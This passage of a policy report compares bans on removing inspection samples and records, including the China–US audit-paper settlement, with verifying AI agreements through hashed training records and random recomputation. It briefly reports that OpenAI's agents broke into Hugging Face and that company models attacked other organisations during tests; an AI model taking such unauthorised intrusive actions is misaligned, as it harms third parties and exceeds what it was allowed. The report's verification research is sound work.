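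The inspectors also need seals, an unbroken chain of custody and reference samples of known content. A ban doesn't interfere with any of these. But a laboratory that recognises the reference samples can analyse them honestly and falsify the results for the rest.

The last requirement is that another laboratory, outside the host's control, checks some of the real samples. Suppose the Rokkasho laboratory handled 350 samples a year and falsified five of them. (The five are invented, and nothing suggests that the laboratory has falsified any.) Inspectors seal a spare portion of every sample before the analysis, then choose 35 at random to send abroad. The chance that they miss all five false results is

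(315/350) × (314/349) × (313/348) × (312/347) × (311/346) ≈ 0.59.

They would therefore catch at least one false result about 41 percent of the time, assuming the foreign laboratory recognises every false result it checks. Sending 70 samples would raise that to about 67 percent. If only one result were falsified that year, checking 35 samples would catch it 10 percent of the time. Random checks are better at deterring repeated cheating than at deterring a single lie about the most important sample, so inspectors also need the right to send a particular disputed sample abroad.

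A complete ban on removing samples rules out this last safeguard, whether the samples are chosen at random or because of a dispute. Visiting foreign chemists could retest some of the sealed portions in the host state, but retesting swipes there would be much harder because it requires a very clean laboratory and large, specialised instruments.

Proficiency tests are a weaker substitute, because they show that a laboratory can get the right answer but not that it reported the right answer in a disputed case. Experience at Rokkasho doesn't establish how well a resident laboratory would work under a ban, because Japan allows samples to leave and no other government has had to rely on the laboratory's results to settle an accusation against Japan.

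The American and Indian bans let inspectors take their measurements home. A ban that also covered records, which some governments might want for AI models, would stop experts abroad from checking the raw data. Rokkasho provides a partial solution for documents. Ehinger and Johnson recommend keeping the most sensitive design information at the plant, in a controlled area under both IAEA and state seals, so that neither side can open it without the other noticing. Inspectors can return to compare the documents with what they see, but only as long as the host lets them in.

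## Chinese audit papers: a removal ban on records and how it was settled

From 2009, China required anyone auditing a Chinese company listed abroad to keep the working papers they created in China inside the country. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of audit firms, therefore couldn't properly inspect those auditors, and the two countries reached a workable arrangement only in 2022. Records are easier to share than chemical samples because an inspector can take a copy and leave the original, but the copy can reveal everything in the original.

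### What the working papers show

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. The auditor's published opinion gives little evidence of how carefully the auditor worked. That evidence is in the working papers, which record the auditor's checks and their results.

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to oversee these auditors. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. Firms are subject to these inspections wherever they are based. Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, said that more than 50 jurisdictions had complied and only China and Hong Kong had not (Gensler (2022), in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations*).

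The PCAOB inspects the auditor, not the listed company, but an auditor's files can contain a lot about the company, such as its contracts and customers. Some of the Chinese companies listed in New York were state-owned.

### How China kept the papers at home

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the SEC's counterpart, cited national security when it issued the 2009 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Under the rules, Chinese officials were also to carry out most on-site inspections, and foreign regulators were to rely on the results. Later laws on securities, data security and personal information further limited sending documents abroad.

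Audit firms faced conflicting demands from Chinese and American law. According to Mondaq's *Sharing audit papers across borders*, they said they couldn't give papers to American authorities without risking punishment in China. In 2011 and 2012 the SEC asked Chinese audit firms for papers on ten companies it was investigating for fraud. The firms refused, and SEC lawyers sought to have them censured or barred from practising before the agency.

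Chinese officials would give the PCAOB access to the papers only under a cooperation agreement and after reviewing them first. Other countries had similar legal requirements, and the PCAOB had signed agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, according to its own report, quoted in Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. Its agreements with China, though, either fell through or didn't work. A 2013 memorandum covered investigations of suspected wrongdoing but gave the PCAOB no right to carry out regular inspections. A pilot inspection programme began in 2016 but soon stalled because the PCAOB thought it was getting too little access.

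China let some audit papers leave the country, so its ban was never absolute, unlike the American ban on chemical samples. The CSRC said in April 2020 that it had given the PCAOB papers on 14 companies, according to *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### The threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law in December 2020. It required the SEC to identify listed companies whose audit firms the PCAOB could not inspect or investigate "completely" because of a foreign government's position. If a company was identified three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in its shares in the United States.

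On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB reported that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Its report named 35 mainland firms and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Conventus Law (2022). That made 2021 the first of the three years, so trading bans could begin in 2024. The Congressional Research Service estimated that about 200 Chinese companies, worth about $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges. They made up about 2.5 percent of the American market.

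The SEC's earlier case had pressured audit firms, which couldn't change Chinese law. The new act instead threatened the companies, including state-owned ones, and Beijing had much more reason to care about their access to American investors.

### The terms of August 2022

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. They did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, and the two sides described it differently. The main differences appear in the Congressional Research Service's comparison and in accounts by the law firms Hogan Lovells and Davis Polk (*U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*).

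| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB chooses alone | The two sides discuss plans beforehand |
| Access to papers | Inspectors see complete papers, with nothing redacted | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Restricted data, such as personal details | Inspectors may view it under a special procedure | Special measures protect it |
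| Keeping and sharing information | The PCAOB keeps what it needs and can pass it to the SEC | Chinese data and privacy laws apply |
| Interviews | The PCAOB questions audit staff directly | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Place of work | Inspectors travel to Hong Kong | Inspectors must work from Hong Kong |

Some of these differences are mostly a matter of emphasis. For example, the PCAOB could choose an audit on its own and then discuss travel and interview dates with Chinese officials. The positions on data are harder to reconcile, because a right for inspectors to keep whatever they need conflicts with a law that lets Chinese officials block a transfer.

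The main compromise was the view-only procedure, which lets inspectors read material but not normally take a copy. It applied to a limited set of restricted data, and Gensler said the PCAOB had already used it with some other jurisdictions. According to Hogan Lovells' summary of the American position, the PCAOB could retain even restricted data if it needed to. The agreement's text is secret, so it isn't clear who would decide if Chinese officials objected.

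View-only access probably hinders inspectors little in most reviews of audit work. They can judge whether an auditor tested a company's payroll without taking away the employees' names. The restriction is a bigger problem in a fraud investigation, where investigators may need to find out whether a customer exists. They would then want to take the customer's name away, check it against other records and show it to colleagues.

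Sending the papers through the CSRC also gave China some protection, because Chinese officials knew what the inspectors had asked for and received. Hogan Lovells advised audit firms not to respond directly to the PCAOB or SEC without involving Chinese regulators. An official could have removed a page, though inspectors might have noticed the gap by comparing the papers or questioning the people who wrote them.

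Inspectors were less likely to notice material that had never reached the auditor. The CSRC said audit papers don't generally contain state secrets, and it made listed companies responsible for protecting sensitive information. Hogan Lovells pointed out that some restricted data might therefore never reach an audit firm's files. The PCAOB could have complete access to the papers and still miss that data. At worst, an auditor who lacked an important document would have done an inadequate audit, which the inspectors could criticise without learning what the document contained.

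### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), they inspected two firms, the mainland firm KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They began with five audits, three at one firm and two at the other. After learning more about the firms' work, they added two audits, one per firm, in which the firm had assisted another auditor. They added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day.

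Those additions are better evidence that the inspectors chose freely than the original selection is. If Chinese officials had prepared only the files on an agreed list, the inspectors' requests for other files would probably have exposed this.

The PCAOB deliberately chose audits of the kinds that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. The Congressional Research Service had reported in September that the first batch did not include companies managed by the central government. Both statements could be true, since provinces and cities also own large companies. Two weeks before the agreement, five big state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Leaving the exchange can prevent the PCAOB from inspecting a company's future audits, though not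 its past ones.

The inspectors read thousands of pages in Hong Kong. To test the promise that they could keep information, they asked for one batch of documents halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end. The PCAOB said Chinese authorities met both deadlines and handed over everything requested, without redactions. Its investigators also took testimony from the witnesses they had chosen, finishing on 11 November.

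On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding, resetting the three-year count towards a trading ban. The PCAOB had judged its own access and had an interest in announcing a success. But it described specific tests that China could have failed, and a false announcement would have been risky because members of Congress were watching closely.

In its final reports, published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits, or 87.5 percent of the total. Such a deficiency means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, but the company's accounts may still have been correct. The percentage is a poor estimate for Chinese audits in general because the PCAOB inspected only eight and favours risky ones. The PCAOB had said the previous December that the early findings resembled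 those from first inspections in other countries. Still, investors had relied on these audits without any regulator telling them about the problems.

### The arrangement in 2025 and 2026

Two weeks after the PCAOB withdrew its finding, a US spending act cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The PCAOB can also issue a new finding whenever China obstructs it, without waiting for an annual review. It doesn't appear to have issued one since 2022.

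In 2025 the bigger threat to the arrangement came from Washington, where the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The provision didn't become law. If it had, the SEC might have had to negotiate access again, because the PCAOB was the American party to the agreement.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first visit there by a head of the board. He observed inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The Shanghai inspections suggest that China has relaxed its insistence on holding them in Hong Kong. After four years the agreement was still not secure, as Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of it at the time of the visit.

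### Why China agreed

The threat of delisting probably did the most to settle the dispute. The Congressional Research Service thought the act had likely prompted the deal, and the PCAOB credited it with giving the board leverage. The PCAOB had reason to praise a law that strengthened it, but the timing supports its claim. China signed within 21 months of the act becoming law, after more than a decade of talks that had produced no regular inspections. In April 2022, China had already published draft rules that dropped the demand for Chinese officials to lead on-site inspections.

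The threat to delist Chinese companies worked partly because the United States could carry it out alone. Congress had written the penalty and the timetable into law, so the SEC couldn't let the deadline pass to avoid a dispute. Delisting would have hurt American investors too, but Chinese companies would have lost access to the world's largest capital market.

Sharing copies made it easier for China to concede. The originals stayed in China, Chinese officials handled the papers, and the most sensitive details were view-only. These terms let China comply without giving up its claim to control the papers. They can't explain the settlement on their own, because the PCAOB had offered similar arrangements to other countries for years and China had still not accepted a workable version.

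### The same bargain between rival governments

A government could easily keep its original records at home under an agreement with a rival, since an inspector with a faithful copy rarely needs the original. But keeping the originals protects the host only if it cares about possessing them or the risk of losing them. If the information itself is secret, as with the weights of an AI model, a copy reveals what the host wanted to protect.

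View-only access protects secrets better, but a hostile reader can still memorise a name or a number. It suits large files in which no single page matters much. It also works only if inspectors can reach a conclusion by reading, and a chemist can't analyse a sample that way.

A large penalty for refusal would be harder to reproduce. In the audit dispute, American regulators wanted access to the audits of Chinese companies, which wanted American capital. In an arms agreement, the governments would inspect each other, so one that imposed a penalty could expect the other to retaliate against its companies or refuse to admit its inspectors. The Convention's trade restrictions on non-members put pressure on countries to join, but they don't automatically apply to a member that blocks one sample. Rival governments could agree in advance on automatic penalties, such as restrictions on trade in advanced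 chips, but each would have to accept that it might face them itself.

The penalty also has to matter more to the host than keeping its secret. Most audit papers contain ordinary business information, so China gave up relatively little to protect companies worth more than a trillion dollars. A government hiding a weapons programme might accept a much greater loss. Iraq held back its missile engines while under UN trade sanctions far harsher than a delisting.

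## The demand that AI model weights, code and logs stay at home

China refused American inspectors full access to audit papers for more than a decade before it relented. No government has had a similar dispute over AI models, because no treaty gives foreign inspectors a right to examine them. The demand that model weights, code and logs stay in the host state is therefore mostly an assumption. Researchers who design inspection schemes expect governments to make it, and they are probably right. Chinese law already restricts giving data to foreign authorities, the United States briefly controlled exports of weights, and AI companies withhold some of this material even from evaluators they invite.

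### An assumption more than a demand

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, covers only checks that could be both effective and confidential. It defines confidential checks as those that protect sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access and above all from theft.

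In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine the United States and China checking each other. They want each side to be able to test the other's models without seeing its sensitive data. They also suggest using strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre, so that inspectors who have to monitor every running copy of a model can more easily keep track of where the copies are. A removal ban would therefore help these inspectors. It doesn't help chemical weapons inspectors in the same way, because sending a sample to The Hague doesn't make the plant any harder to inspect.

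No government or leading AI company appears to have said publicly that it would refuse to give weights, code or logs to an international inspector. One of the nearest statements is Donald Trump's declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) That suggests he would dislike an international inspectorate, but the statement doesn't mention inspectors or weights.

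Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives these as reasons for showing such material to selected evaluators instead of the public, not for refusing to show it to an inspector.

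The researchers' assumption could be wrong in either direction. A government might not let foreign inspectors into the data centre at all, or it might hand over more than expected if the consequences of refusing were serious enough, as China did with the audit papers.

### China's rule on foreign requests for data

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the clearest legal barrier. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, which covers weights, code and logs. In serious cases the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan, which is little money for a large AI company, but they can also suspend its business, which is a much more serious penalty.

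The article directs the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. If China signed a treaty that let inspectors take copies, its officials could approve each transfer without changing the law. India's statute, by contrast, gives officials no power to let a chemical sample leave the country.

It's also unclear whether Article 36 would apply to an international inspectorate, which is neither a court nor a police force. But a Chinese company would be unwise to assume that it doesn't, and would almost certainly ask for approval first.

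China's Personal Information Protection Law has a similar approval rule for personal information, which would cover any log containing users' conversations. Companies also need an official security assessment before sending abroad anything the state classes as "important data". Since 2020, China's list of export-restricted technologies has included some AI methods, such as those for personalised recommendations. A company might need an export licence to hand over code that uses them.

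### America's short-lived control on weights

The Biden administration published the first American export control on model weights in January 2025, during its last week in office. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It would have made it very hard for an American company to give a copy to a Chinese inspector, and a copy for an international agency abroad would probably have needed a licence too.

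The control never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally repeal it. It does not appear to have replaced the part on weights. An act of Congress stops an inspector from taking a few millilitres of solvent to a foreign laboratory, but no comparable statute covers AI model weights. The company that owns the weights could still refuse to hand them over, and the Commerce Department could bring back the control by regulation, without a vote in Congress.

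Older export rules also remain in force, and one of them would affect even an inspector who took nothing away. American law treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If the code at a data centre in Texas were on the control list, a foreign inspector might need a licence just to read it. Unlike China's audit settlement, the American rules don't distinguish between viewing controlled code and copying it.

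### What a copy gives away

The American mock inspections showed that a chemical sample can reveal a plant's product and parts of its process. But someone with a sample would have only clues and a few grams of material, and would still have to build a plant to make the product.

Someone who copies the weights of an AI model has the finished product, and only needs enough suitable chips to run it. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards. Nor is size much of an obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up

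1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes,

which fits on a drive the size of a hand. (The trillion is an illustrative figure, since leading companies rarely publish the size of their models.)

Model weights also can't be returned the way a laboratory returns leftover sample material, because an inspectorate could hand back the drive and keep a perfect duplicate. The host could never confirm that no duplicate existed. These concerns don't apply to models whose developers have published the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done with several of its own, because an inspector could download those at home.

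A competitor would learn more about how a company made its model from the code and training records than from the weights. The code and records contain methods that may have taken years to develop, and many of those methods are short enough to remember.

A dispute over redactions in November 2026 showed how seriously Anthropic takes this. The company had given METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

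Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This argument is about safety as well as commerce, and a government could make the same argument to a foreign inspector. The argument also suits the company, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing the redacted text.

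A removal ban would protect weights much better than code. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, but an inspector who has read the training code can remember its best idea. To protect the code, the host would have to stop inspectors from reading the sensitive parts, which would hinder their work more than a ban on copying would.

Logs are the most varied of the three. Some contain users' conversations, which may include medical details or company secrets. Others list accounts, machines and security alerts, and would help an intruder plan an attack. A rival could use even a plain record of which job ran on which chips to work out how much computing power a company has and when its next model is due. A host could release some logs and hold back others, much as a chemical plant can show its production records but not its research. The inspectors would then have to trust the host to sort the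 logs properly.

### British tests on American machines

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has tested American models by agreement with the companies that make them. It has no legal power to demand access. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

In a typical test, the model runs on machines that the company or its cloud provider controls. The institute sends it questions and tasks over a network, and the answers come back to Britain. If the task is to break into a computer network, the institute can simulate one on its own machines and run the model's commands there. Companies have sometimes given the institute more than the public gets, such as versions with the safeguards turned off and technical details of how the safeguards work.

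Questions, answers and some documents therefore cross the border, while the weights and training code stay with the company. The examiner keeps the full record of the test and can analyse it for as long as it likes, roughly as inspectors can with their measurements from an American chemical plant.

The institute also has secrets to protect. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain information that a government would rather not send to a private company's servers. If the company keeps the questions, it could also train its next model to do well on them.

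The institute also has to trust the company to connect it to the right model, much as inspectors have to trust a chemical plant's software when the plant's chemists run the test. The risk that the company will substitute another model seems small when it has volunteered for testing and would suffer badly if caught. The risk would be much larger if the model belonged to a rival government's weapons programme.

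### What Brussels can ask for

The European Commission can compel any company that sells general-purpose AI models in the European Union to cooperate, wherever the company is based. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and other information. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate large-scale risks, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. It may request access through the same kind of network connection that the British institute uses, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

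The text mentions code but not weights, although the Commission could argue that "technical means" includes them. The Commission must protect any trade secrets and source code it receives. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission could also restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Like the threat to delist Chinese companies, these penalties work because the companies want access to a large market. They would not apply to a military model that nobody sells in Europe.

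The AI Office's first step was to send companies written requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training material.

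The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and that some of the requests had gone to Chinese companies.

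The Chinese companies may face the same conflict that audit firms faced after 2009. If the Commission counts as a foreign law enforcement body, the companies need Beijing's approval before they send it data stored in China. A company could probably avoid the problem by writing a new, general description of its safety practices for the reply. Avoiding it would be harder if the Commission asked for internal test results or source code. None of the companies has publicly refused on these grounds.

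So far, written answers have crossed the border, and the public accounts mention no transfer of weights or code. That could change, because the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it. The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but gave no details, etailment reported. The environments might connect to a model on the company's machines, but to run the model on its own hardware, the Commission would need the weights.

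American companies already let cloud providers run some of their models in European data centres. The companies seem to care more about who controls the machines than about which country the weights are in. A rule based on national borders, like the American rule on chemical samples, would address that concern poorly, because it would allow a transfer to an insecure building in the same country and forbid one to a secure building abroad.

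### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Both later signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside assessment. By mid-November, evaluators had agreed on terms with both companies.

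Two versions of a Reuters report describe the terms at Anthropic, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. For OpenAI, the main accounts are OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and announcements by two of the evaluators, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

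| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research (six people for four months), Transluce (six weeks), METR and Goodfire |
| Place of work | Company offices, on company hardware | On-site |
| Access | Internal systems, much as the company's own risk assessors have | Whatever each project needs, which may include saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
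| Publication | No prior approval, but the company can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Public reports, and Apollo may explain the limits on its work |

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It is developing three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, is on that level.

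The two versions of the Reuters report differ on what METR may see. In NDTV's version, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the model), so nobody outside the company can judge whether the design matters for safety. In CNA's version, Anthropic may require redactions on the first two subjects and on certain details of the architecture, so METR can study the design but may not be able to publish those details.

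At OpenAI, the complaints are about evaluators' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they have less than the employee-like access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

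The companies also choose who examines them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The OPCW doesn't let a chemical plant pick its inspectors, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept evaluators picked by an AI company.

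Still, people working on the premises can disagree with the company. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR did this work under an earlier arrangement, separate from the September pledge.

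The boundary in most of these cases is the company's premises, not a national border. METR is American, like the companies it examines, and although Apollo has its roots in London, its team works inside OpenAI. Weights, code and logs stay on the premises, where evaluators study some of them, and the company can redact the evaluators' report before it is released. A host state could offer foreign inspectors the same terms. The inspectors would get much more access than the British institute has through a network connection, but their governments would have to accept the inspectors' conclusions even though they might never see the best evidence for them.

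The European Commission is considering whether to use such evaluators under the AI Act. In November 2026, its *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop the following January. The questions include whether evaluators should see unreleased models, training data and logs of a company's internal use, and on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report. The Commission hasn't decided any of this yet, so the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI may become the starting point.

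### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on 25 September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November, as Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reported.

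That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account. Bessent said the two governments were still establishing the incident channel.

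Trump and Xi Jinping then met in China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Such a promise would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would need records of how each military makes decisions, and those records are probably more secret than any company's code.

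None of these accounts mentions inspections or access to the other side's models. Under the terms announced so far, each country would warn the other when something had gone wrong, and might describe how it tests its models. The weights, code and logs would stay where they are, and neither government could check what the other had told it.

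## Checking an AI agreement without anything leaving the host state

Researchers have sketched how inspectors could check an AI agreement between rivals such as the United States and China while the weights, code, data and logs stay in the host state. If two governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model, and to test every large model for dangerous abilities, each developer would give foreign inspectors hashes of its records. The inspectors would pick parts of the training record at random, and a computer cluster that both sides had checked would repeat those calculations in the host state. Only a short report in an agreed form would leave the country.

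No government is known to have tried the whole procedure. It combines ideas from several papers, and Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

### Hashing the training record

A developer trains a model by starting with random weights and adjusting them in many small steps, each based on a batch of data. At intervals, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Anyone with two neighbouring checkpoints and the data, code and settings can repeat the training between them and check whether it produces the second from the first. Scher and Thiergart thought data centres could start keeping full records of this kind within a year.

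The developer then hashes each file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 32-byte hash whatever the file's size. For a trillion-weight model stored in a 2-terabyte file, the hash is about 60 billion times smaller. Nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the developer later alters a single weight, the file will no longer match the hash the inspectors hold.

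A short log entry can be guessed from its hash. If an entry records only which of 50 projects used a group of chips on a given day, a rival could hash all 50 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing that number only if inspectors check the entry.

A single hash can also cover the whole record. The developer hashes every segment, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove later that a segment belonged to a record of 10,000, the developer supplies the segment and 14 hashes, which total 448 bytes.

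Inspectors may not want to rely on the developer's own software to compute the hashes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on the cables between an AI data centre and the outside world and hashes all the traffic. The inspectors receive only the hashes. An optical splitter on their line gives the host a copy of everything they receive, so the host can confirm that no secrets are leaking. Other splitters let each side monitor the parts of the device that the other side supplied, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The designers had not yet tested the design in hardware, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

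A host that wanted such a scheme would have to word its removal ban carefully, because a ban on removing "records" as absolute as the American and Indian bans on removing chemical samples might keep inspectors from taking out even a 32-byte hash.

### Picking segments and repeating the calculation

The developer has to hand over the hashes before anyone chooses the segments. If it knew the choice in advance, it could do honest work on those segments and invent the rest. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking a paid provider's training, explicitly assumes that the random choice comes only after the provider has finished training and posted its hashes.

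The host worries instead that the inspectors will claim to choose segments at random but pick those with the most valuable methods. The two sides can prevent this with a coin-flip protocol. Each picks a secret number and gives the other its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to determine which segments are chosen. Neither side can steer the choice, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. Cankaya and colleagues use this method for another purpose inside their device, but it would work here too.

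The recomputation takes place in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply, guard and run the chips, much as the IAEA needs control over its instruments at Rokkasho. The host controls everything around the cluster, blocking wireless signals, checking that people don't carry out storage devices, and limiting how much information leaves.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a method for auditing companies' private models, shows what the check itself could look like. It takes a small block of the work, such as a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The program loads the saved weights and the optimiser's state (running values that help set the next adjustment) and hashes them. If either hash is missing from the record, the block fails. The program then checks the hashes of the values that entered and left the block during training. Only after that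 does it repeat the calculation, and the block fails if

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ > τ,

where y is the recorded result, ŷ is the recomputed one and τ is the agreed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, the two results may differ by up to 0.1 percent of the size of the recorded one. The program goes on to check the adjustment to the weights in the same block.

A tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different totals, so an honest developer's results might not match exactly. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove these differences with little overhead when they run a finished model, by recording the random choices and fixing how the chips round. Training is harder to repeat exactly, although in some experiments the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. More recently, Cankaya and colleagues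 report that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has published software that makes its V4 model's calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

Exact repetition may also require the same type of chip the developer used. If American inspectors were checking a model trained on Chinese chips, they might have to put Chinese chips, which could have hidden flaws, in their own cluster. Imitating the chips in software would avoid this, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that it would take on the order of 10,000 times as much computing. Baker and colleagues suggest instead converting the developer's code to run on the inspectors' preferred chips and checking that the results roughly agree.

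When the cluster has finished, the inspectors take the result out. The most restrictive result is a single yes or no on whether the developer complied. The two governments could also let inspectors report which declarations need a closer look. The host can read the message before it leaves, and a few words are easier to check than a file of numbers that might conceal something.

### How many segments inspectors need to check

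Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspectors check n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If 1 percent of the segments are false, 299 checks give

1 − 0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.95,

or a 95 percent chance. The number hardly depends on the length of the record, so 299 checks do about as well on a million segments as on 10,000. They do much worse if the developer falsifies less.

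| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance | Chance of catching one with 299 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | Almost 100 percent |
| 1 percent | 299 | 95 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 26 percent |
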